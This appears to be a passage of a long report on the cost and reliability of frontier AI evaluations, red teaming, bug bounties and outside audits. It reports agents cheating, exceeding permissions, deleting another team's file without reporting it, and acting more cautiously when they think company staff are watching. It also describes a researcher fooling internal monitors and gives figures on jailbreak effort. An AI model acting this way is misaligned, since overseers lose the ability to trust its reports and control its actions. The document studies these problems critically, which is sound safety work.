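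METR has increasingly had to estimate task completion times instead of measuring them. In March 2026, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that more of METR's longest tasks had guessed completion times than measured ones. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

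In November METR added much harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says METR estimated that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set. METR can afford to have an AI attempt such tasks, but it can't easily pay enough people to do so.

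Nine days later, the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much the weakness in the human data matters, reanalysing METR's figures with code written almost entirely by AI. Allowing for errors in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The trend therefore looks fairly secure, while any particular model's horizon is much less certain. If an error of 2.3 times in either direction applied to a 27-hour estimate, the real figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the trend, and ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data.

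### Trials with beginners in a laboratory

The most expensive comparisons test whether AI helps people do something they couldn't otherwise do. A model may answer difficult biology questions without enabling a beginner to do the laboratory work, which also takes manual skill, patience and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong.

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published one of the largest trials of this kind in February 2026, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks representing skills used in work with viruses. They randomly assigned about half to use language models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet.

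Four of the 77 people with AI completed the whole sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

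The cost of the trial does not seem to be public. If each participant had worked 20 hours a week at $25 an hour, their pay would have been about $610,000. Laboratory space, materials and supervisors would have added to that. The trial was also too small to settle the main question. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubles the success rate. In total, that is more than four times as many people as took part.

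Developers had released stronger models by the time the researchers published. A company can't use the result to show that its 2026 model is safe, because nobody in the trial used that model. A campaigner also can't cite the 1.4 figure as proof that AI already helps beginners with dangerous biology. A current answer requires repeating most of the work with new participants, since people who have spent eight weeks in a laboratory are no longer beginners.

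### Why a repeat may give a different answer

A checker with enough money can still fail to reproduce a result, sometimes because the developer has withdrawn the model or changed it without changing its name. Even when the model is available, the settings can affect the score as much as the model does. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold altered GPT-5's score on a set of programming tasks by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's τ-bench score differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and a more widely used one.

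Several companies may host the same open model, which adds another difficulty. When Epoch AI compared these hosts, some cut answers short or returned nothing. Through one route, the instruction that set reasoning effort never reached OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the model performed the same on its low, medium and high settings. Epoch AI ran each comparison four times to save money, although testers usually run the benchmark it used 8 to 32 times. An outsider who gets a lower score than the developer has to rule out these faults before calling the developer's score wrong.

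The grading software can also change the result. HAL had reported that its general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than a specialised one on airline customer service. Liu found that the software had graded only about half of the general agent's attempts and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the rest, the gap disappeared. In another test, a newer version of the grader failed to recognise four older files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error.

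Agents may also cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR's first results for GPT-5.4 suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the suspicious runs and METR excluded the successes that came from cheating. Two testers could therefore run the same model on the same tasks and publish figures that differ by a factor of two, depending on how carefully they read the transcripts.

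METR's standard evaluation consists of six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 runs in total. These could in theory finish in a day, but in practice the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, some tasks need repair, and several people review the runs that software has flagged.

OpenAI recommends that evaluators publish the model's settings, its tools and safeguards, the budget for each attempt, and the checks they made for cheating and broken tasks. Evaluators already have most of this information, so publishing it should take little work, and it would save the next tester from guessing.

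### What brings the bill down

Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, so a $40,000 evaluation would cost between $44 and $4,400 a year later. That saving comes from using a newer, cheaper model of the same ability, so anyone testing a claim about the original model still has to pay whatever its developer charges. The best new models can also make use of larger budgets, and Cottier thought that testing them thoroughly might cost millions of dollars a year. As prices fall, more people can afford a capability that is expensive to demonstrate today, and within a year they may include people who want to misuse it.

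Testers can also avoid paying for the same runs twice by sharing their records. A Hugging Face article describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each testing overlapping models on overlapping tasks. If all four ran PaperBench on the same agent, they would spend a total of $38,000, when one could have run it for $9,500 and shared the records. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, provides a common format for such records and tools for converting existing ones. The argument for sharing is sound, though the coalition also published the article and so has an interest in recommending the project.

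Shared logs let Liu find HAL's mistakes without paying for any runs, but anyone who reused the logs also inherited some of those mistakes. In 68% of 2,334 airline records, HAL had stored the grader's actions as though the agent had taken them, so a count of the agent's actions would have included some of the grader's. Old logs also contain no data on newly released models. Sharing the tasks creates a different problem, because a later model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, but outsiders can't inspect these as easily.

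Automation mostly saves labour. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government body uses it. Other testers can use Hawk instead of building their own system, but they still have to pay for the models. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, recommends using AI to search transcripts for cheating but says testers still need to work on making such tools reliable. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also had trouble with the reliability of their AI readers.

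AI is less useful so far for deciding what to test. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, but according to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests they can't yet take over grading that depends on judgement.

AI models can produce large numbers of test conversations. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to play the user and try to provoke bad behaviour from another, while a third scores the transcripts. A small team can test far more situations this way than by hand, but someone still has to read the worst transcripts and decide whether they show a real danger.

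## Red teaming: what it costs to find a failure and to judge a report of one

Petri and similar tools make it easy to attack a model thousands of times, but a red team still has to find the attacks that work. There is always another attack to try, so testers usually stop when they run out of time or money. A report that they found no way past a model's safeguards means little unless they also say how many hours they spent, how skilled they were and what access they had.

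### Why each failure costs more than the last

Testers tend to find the easy failures first. Suppose a system has five weaknesses, and a skilled tester looking for all of them at once would find them after 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 hours on average. If the tester is equally likely in every hour to find a weakness not yet found, the chance of finding one with an average search time of *t* within *h* hours is 1 − e^(−*h*/*t*).

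| Average search time | Chance of finding it in 10 hours | Chance of finding it in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 4 hours | 92% | almost 100% |
| 16 hours | 46% | almost 100% |
| 64 hours | 14% | 96% |
| 256 hours | 4% | 54% |

On average, the tester would find about 2.6 weaknesses in the first 10 hours and another 1.9 in the next 190. The time spent per weakness rises from about 4 hours to about 98.

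Suppose the developer then fixes the three easiest weaknesses and asks two equally skilled teams to try again. One spends 10 hours, or $1,500 at $150 an hour, and has an 82% chance of finding nothing. The other spends 200 hours, or $30,000, and has a 98% chance of finding at least one remaining weakness. The first team will probably report that the safeguards held and the second that they failed, though both tested the same system competently. By the rule of three, the first team's result shows only that similar testers would need more than about three hours on average to get past the safeguards.

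People who look for failures in existing records face the same problem. In July 2026 the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and audited all 1,518 runs individually. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that under ordinary instructions 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, or about 15% of all runs under those instructions. NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of the logs it examined from the Cybench test. The models differed, so Dreadnode's closer reading may not explain the whole gap, but a low count from a quick audit is weak evidence that cheating is rare.

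### Expert hours as a measure of a safeguard

A determined expert can usually get past a model's safeguards eventually, so the more useful question is how long that takes. AISI looks for universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says AISI's testers found one in every system they examined, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

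In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) said the time needed to jailbreak a model had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours. He said that jailbreaks for biological misuse could take five hours when those for other harmful content took 10 minutes, and that the time varied between companies' latest models from about 30 minutes to about five hours. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credited the gains to companies' investment in safeguards.

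This explains how a developer and its critics can both be right. Davies described models that look robust in the system card, but people quickly get toxic replies from them and post these online. The developer may have worked hard on protecting against biological misuse, while the critics tried something it had protected less. AISI says the time is increasing only for certain models and kinds of request, but the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called the change a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which is easy to read as a general trend.

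Search times also vary a lot by chance. Under the example's assumptions, if a system takes seven hours to break on average, testers would break it within 45 minutes about one time in ten. The figure also measures only the time to the first success. Once someone publishes a working technique, other attackers can copy it in minutes until the developer blocks it.

Still, "an expert needs more than seven hours on average" is a much better safety claim than "our safeguards are strong". A comparable team could support it with 95% confidence by searching for 21 hours without success, which would cost $3,150 at the rate above. If a developer published such a figure for each kind of misuse, critics would have a specific claim to test, provided they could find equally skilled testers.

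### What prizes buy

A bounty or competition can buy far more hours of work than a developer would pay for directly, because most participants are paid nothing. In spring 2025 AISI and Gray Swan, a company that tests and protects AI systems, ran a month-long public competition in which participants tried to make 22 models carry out 44 kinds of harmful action. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded. Participants received $171,800 in prizes.

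The prizes averaged about $2.77 per break, but many breaks probably exploited the same few weaknesses. If participants tried every action on every model, the prizes came to $177 for each of the 968 combinations. At one minute per attempt, participants worked 30,000 hours for an average of less than $6 an hour, so their labour was worth much more than the prizes.

Many people who enter red-teaming competitions win nothing. For Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants, of whom only 1,179 broke a model. Together, the 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, or more than 1,200 each on average. Gray Swan has paid just over $1 million across 19 competitions.

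Developers' own bounties pay more for each success because the task is harder. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for a version of Claude guarded by new classifiers. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025 the company opened a revised version to the public for a week. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, which averages $13,750 per winner, or about $15 for each hour spent by all participants.

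Anthropic had changed the system between the two tests, partly so that it would refuse fewer harmless questions, so effort alone doesn't explain the difference in results. But the first result didn't prove that no universal jailbreak existed. A $15,000 prize pays for 150 hours at $100 an hour. Sensible experts won't try if they expect to need longer than that or think a rival will get there first, so the prize will go unclaimed whether or not the system is secure.

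### A tracker that anyone can read

Bounty hunters usually report to the developer, so customers may never learn what they found. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched a tracker that publishes results from 17 safety tests, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran each of 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated working environments and repeated each variant five times.

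*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in several teams' shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

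OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is therefore clear, but the order of the leading models is less certain.

A model that scores low on these scenarios may still cheat at other work. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI gave five leading models cyber tests and that all five took banned shortcuts. When asked afterwards, the models described this as wrong less than half the time. AISI's tests are more useful to a company that wants an agent to test its network, though Gray Swan's scenarios are probably more useful to one that wants an agent for office work.

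In the earlier example, 1,000 businesses each needed the same $200,000 check and none had reason to buy it alone. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and lets anyone reuse the results. It can afford to because the tests help its business. Link (2026) says in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* that the company uses attacks from its competitions to train the security products it sells. Venture capital firms Wing and Madrona led a $40 million investment in Gray Swan in May.

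Gray Swan's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so it is grading companies that pay it for other work. According to Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, its co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on the board of OpenAI, whose model came first in the cheating test. Gray Swan has a written policy on conflicts of interest, and its results don't all favour the same companies. Google's newest models, for example, were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. But Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test to check the ranking.

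The tracker also gives some sense of how much persistence helps an attacker. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attack gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's protections against biological misuse at 2.9%. If attacks succeeded independently, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attacks aren't independent, but the 2.9% figure clearly doesn't measure the risk from someone who keeps trying.

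### When the report is wrong

So far, finding the failure has taken more work than judging the report. The opposite is true of a false report, since anyone can describe a flaw that doesn't exist, and the people responsible for the system then have to work out whether it's real.

The volunteers who maintain curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have dealt with this for years. In 2019 curl began offering money for reports of security flaws. By the time the scheme closed, it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or roughly $1,150 each. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated junk and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. In earlier years, more than 15% had.

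Stenberg said three or four people usually looked at each report, each for half an hour to three hours, which adds up to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. With one valid report in 20, curl's volunteers were spending 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability, on top of the bounty. At the earlier rate of 15%, they would have spent 10 to 80 hours.

By Stenberg's figures, about three-quarters of the reports were neither obvious AI junk nor valid. Some AI-assisted reports were useful. Later in 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to compile a long list of possible faults in curl, and the maintainers made about 50 fixes as a result. But the payments gave people a reason to send in guesses, and Stenberg ended them in January 2026.

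The reports have since improved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that maintainers have gone from receiving "mostly slop" from language models to receiving high-quality reports. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but curl's recent experience partly supports it. Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic and had gone through 34 by 6 November. Six were real vulnerabilities of low severity, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and nine were still undecided. Of the 25 decided reports, 24% were valid, which is far better than 5%, but curl's volunteers still had to examine about three wrong reports for every right one.

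### 217 fixed and 4,866 waiting

Those reports came from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find software flaws with its Mythos models. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual findings in open-source programs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, compares the project's results with Anthropic's claims. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the full breakdown as of 2 November.

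| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found by a model but not yet in the public ledger | 30,617 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Duplicate of another report | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Garrity called the number of fixes "a staggering failure". The fixes are 0.6% of everything the models found, but about 4% of what maintainers have been told about and could have fixed. Even 4% may be too low, because Garrity's own list has 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, more than twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed, and Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products.

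A flaw that nobody has fixed can still be real. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside experts confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed, or 94.2%. For the confirmed findings, the delay lies mainly in reporting and repair. Duplicates aren't false alarms either, since two people can find the same real flaw. But the 94.2% doesn't apply to the tens of thousands of findings that nobody has reviewed. It may not apply to all of the 4,866 either, because the ledger may include some of the nearly 5,000 unchecked reports that Anthropic has sent to maintainers who asked for everything.

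VulnCheck was right to ask how Anthropic calculates the rate, which had risen from 91.4% in about two months. Between 26 August and 2 November, the number of reviewed findings grew by 1,368, while the number confirmed grew by 1,433. New reviews alone can't explain that, so Anthropic must have reclassified or removed at least 65 older findings that had not previously counted as valid. There may be a good reason, such as a maintainer accepting a flaw on a second look, but it can't be determined from the totals.

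The backlog is growing quickly. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 2,096 findings reported to maintainers and 202 fixed. Eight weeks later, the number reported had more than doubled, but only 15 more had been fixed. Anthropic's reviewers can't keep up either. In October, the company had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws and described its human capacity to check them as the bottleneck.

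### Ways to cut the sorting, and whom they shut out

Anthropic's answer is OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project only if its maintainers ask. The maintainers have to sort the findings themselves, but they can at least choose when to take on that work. However, a project with one tired volunteer may never sign up, and its flaws would then remain.

Ending payments for reports, as curl did, removes one reason to send guesses. It also drives away people who search for flaws for a living, and it does not deter those who report for free, such as Anthropic.

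A refundable deposit would discourage guessing while keeping the reward. Suppose a project pays $1,000 for a valid report, and someone uses AI to produce reports for $1 each, of which 5% are valid. The sender earns $49 per report on average. If each report also requires a $60 deposit, which the sender loses when the report is invalid, the sender loses $8 per report on average. A careful researcher whose reports are valid half the time would still make an average of $470 per report, not counting their time.

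A $60 deposit is a lot of money in some countries, however, and sending it abroad can be difficult. Anthropic could pay the deposits on all 4,866 of its outstanding reports for less than $300,000, so they would hardly restrain the largest sender. Deposits work worst for projects that pay no reward, because a volunteer could only lose money. The project also shouldn't keep forfeited deposits, or it would profit by rejecting valid reports.

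Some projects instead screen reporters by their record. HackerOne, a platform that has handled curl's reports, scores people on their past submissions and lets projects restrict those with low scores. This saves time when a few people send most of the junk, but it disadvantages newcomers, including an employee or customer who notices one serious flaw and will never report another. If the platform lets every newcomer submit a few reports without restriction, a spammer can keep opening new accounts.

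For ordinary software, the best rule is probably to require a working demonstration of the fault. The reporter supplies a small program that triggers it, and a maintainer can run that program on a clean, isolated copy of the software in minutes. The rule excludes people who can spot a mistake in code but can't build a demonstration. It is also harder to apply to AI models. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 attempts, a checker needs about 3,000 attempts to be reasonably sure of seeing it again. And someone who thinks a chatbot has given accurate help with a weapon can't be expected to prove it by building one, so an expert has to judge the answer.

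Software can do the first round of sorting. Suppose a project receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are valid, and the software passes 90% of the valid reports and 10% of the others. People then have to read only 140 reports, 45 of them valid. At three hours per report, this saves 2,580 hours but misses five valid reports. These are likely to be the ones that look least like earlier valid reports, perhaps because the flaw is of a new kind or the reporter writes poor English. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, the maintainers would have to read about 390 of the 860 rejected reports, which would take nearly half the time saved.

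## What limits outside auditors: access, time and staff

Someone who doubts a claim about a leading AI model usually has to ask the developer for the model, the records or both. The developer then decides what the auditor sees, for how long, and often what the auditor may publish. By contrast, a volunteer who doubts a report about curl can read the program's code and run it.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor check

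| Access | A claim that needs it | Why less access isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | "This chatbot gives users the recipe" | Without it, a checker has only someone's screenshot |
| The model without its safeguards | "The model couldn't help with this attack even if the filters failed" | On the public version, a refusal may come from the filters |
| The model's written reasoning | "The model attacked because it thought the target was part of the exercise" | The same actions fit several motives |
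| Weights, the numbers inside a model that training sets | "This prompt draws a harmful answer less than once in a billion tries" | Plain sampling would take about three billion clean runs |
| Internal documents and logs | "Our bioweapon filters cover all our traffic" | An outsider can't see which traffic bypasses them |
| Staff interviews | "Employees know of a danger that the company hasn't written down" | No document contains it |

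An auditor may get one kind of access and lack another that sounds less sensitive. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR saw confidential training data and interviewed researchers, but Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none.

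Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company developing it long before release, and that risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.

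To test that kind of monitoring, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic in early 2026, playing a misbehaving AI agent. According to METR, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do most of their hard thinking in writing that monitors can read, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. A critic with only the public interface could not have found the weakness, and Anthropic's defenders could not have shown why it was less serious than it sounded.

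### Secret models and secret tests

Developers keep their weights private because anyone who copies them has the model, while evaluators such as Gray Swan keep their tests private so that they don't end up in training. These precautions conflict. If an evaluator sends a private test through the developer's interface, the questions pass through the developer's computers, and the evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the test on its own computers, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights.

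In 2026 Andrew Trask and others proposed "double blind" evaluations, in which neither side sees the other's secret. One way is to use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer sends in an encrypted model and the evaluator sends in an encrypted test. A program that both sides have inspected runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the agreed result, such as a score. The hardware can also sign a record of the program's and model's hashes, so the evaluator can later confirm which model the program tested.

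An enclave works best for a fixed test that software can grade. A red teamer has to read each reply before choosing the next attack, and an expert grading a laboratory protocol has to see the protocol. An enclave also wouldn't reveal a forgotten setting in the developer's own systems.

It also wouldn't stop the model from reading the test and inferring who wrote it. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that leading models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. According to Krywko, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the identity they presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically when they took the person for an AI company employee. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the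 person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot.

A small average effect can still distort an estimate of a rare failure. Suppose a model misbehaves in two of every 1,000 conversations with the public, but in one of every 1,000 that appear to be with company staff. The difference is only a tenth of a percentage point, yet an auditor whose conversations look like an employee's would underestimate the public rate by half. This could particularly affect auditors who work on a developer's premises, using its equipment.

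Chiodo's answer is to sample the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this can't reveal new problems before they happen. Both seem right. An auditor would probably need samples of real use to estimate the current failure rate, and artificial tests to look for failures that haven't happened yet.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

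METR's November assessment shows that an outsider with unusual access can learn a lot, though little of it may reach the public. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research.

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and training, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR took no payment, though it used free computing credits from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

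Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

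Readers can examine part of the evidence. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

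METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled and we divide the increase in that proportion, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

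The assessment also found that the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report worded one claim differently. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence may have been literally true, but readers needed the private version to see how close the estimate was to two.

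### What the redactions hid

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic had removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

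The secret material doesn't seem to have narrowed METR's headline estimate much, since the final range, from 1.3 to 3, is about as wide as the range from the benchmark analyses. It probably mattered more for judging how much of the speed-up AI had caused and whether anything would soon slow it down. A legislator would most want to see the evidence on those two questions.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable safety argument as well as a commercial one, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the problem worse. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said the public had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than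 would be ideal".

A legislative committee or regulator with its own experts could read the unredacted report and check METR's reasoning without publishing Anthropic's methods. The public would still have to trust someone's judgment, but not METR's alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

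### Four companies and a silent exit

Earlier in the year, METR had negotiated access on a larger scale for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and see private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve, though they received a courtesy copy a week before the planned publication date. METR published on 19 May, 13 weeks after the start of the period it was assessing, and any earlier negotiations would have added to that time.

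Companies could withdraw without METR telling the public, as long as they did so before approving the use of their non-public information. METR offered this to persuade companies to take part, but it limits what readers can infer from the result. If a fifth company had joined and left after seeing an unfavourable draft, the public would have seen the same list of four companies.

METR also disclosed that it mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, set a relatively high bar for contesting them, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful auditor might do the same without any pressure, but METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected such decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.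 One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

### Employee-like access, and something less

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised something similar. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members had company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

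A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The terms were narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
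|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | METR decides, with no veto for Anthropic | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
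| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive material | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public material |

Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. At least one of the models it will study is internal-only. Because customers cannot try that model, Transluce's results on it are the ones the public could least easily get elsewhere, but the agreement keeps them out of the public report. Transluce will still give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can publish a list of what it asked to see and whether OpenAI agreed.

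Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently, an unusual restriction quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a month. If the logs Apollo Research can see don't cover that month and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, the public will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken rumors, but it also gives the company a large say in whether its own employees' testimony is published.

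The other two assessors have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked like contract work, which may well improve safety but gives outsiders less information.

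In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These terms fall well short of what Altman promised, though it is too early to judge the results.

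### Can evaluators inside a company stay independent?

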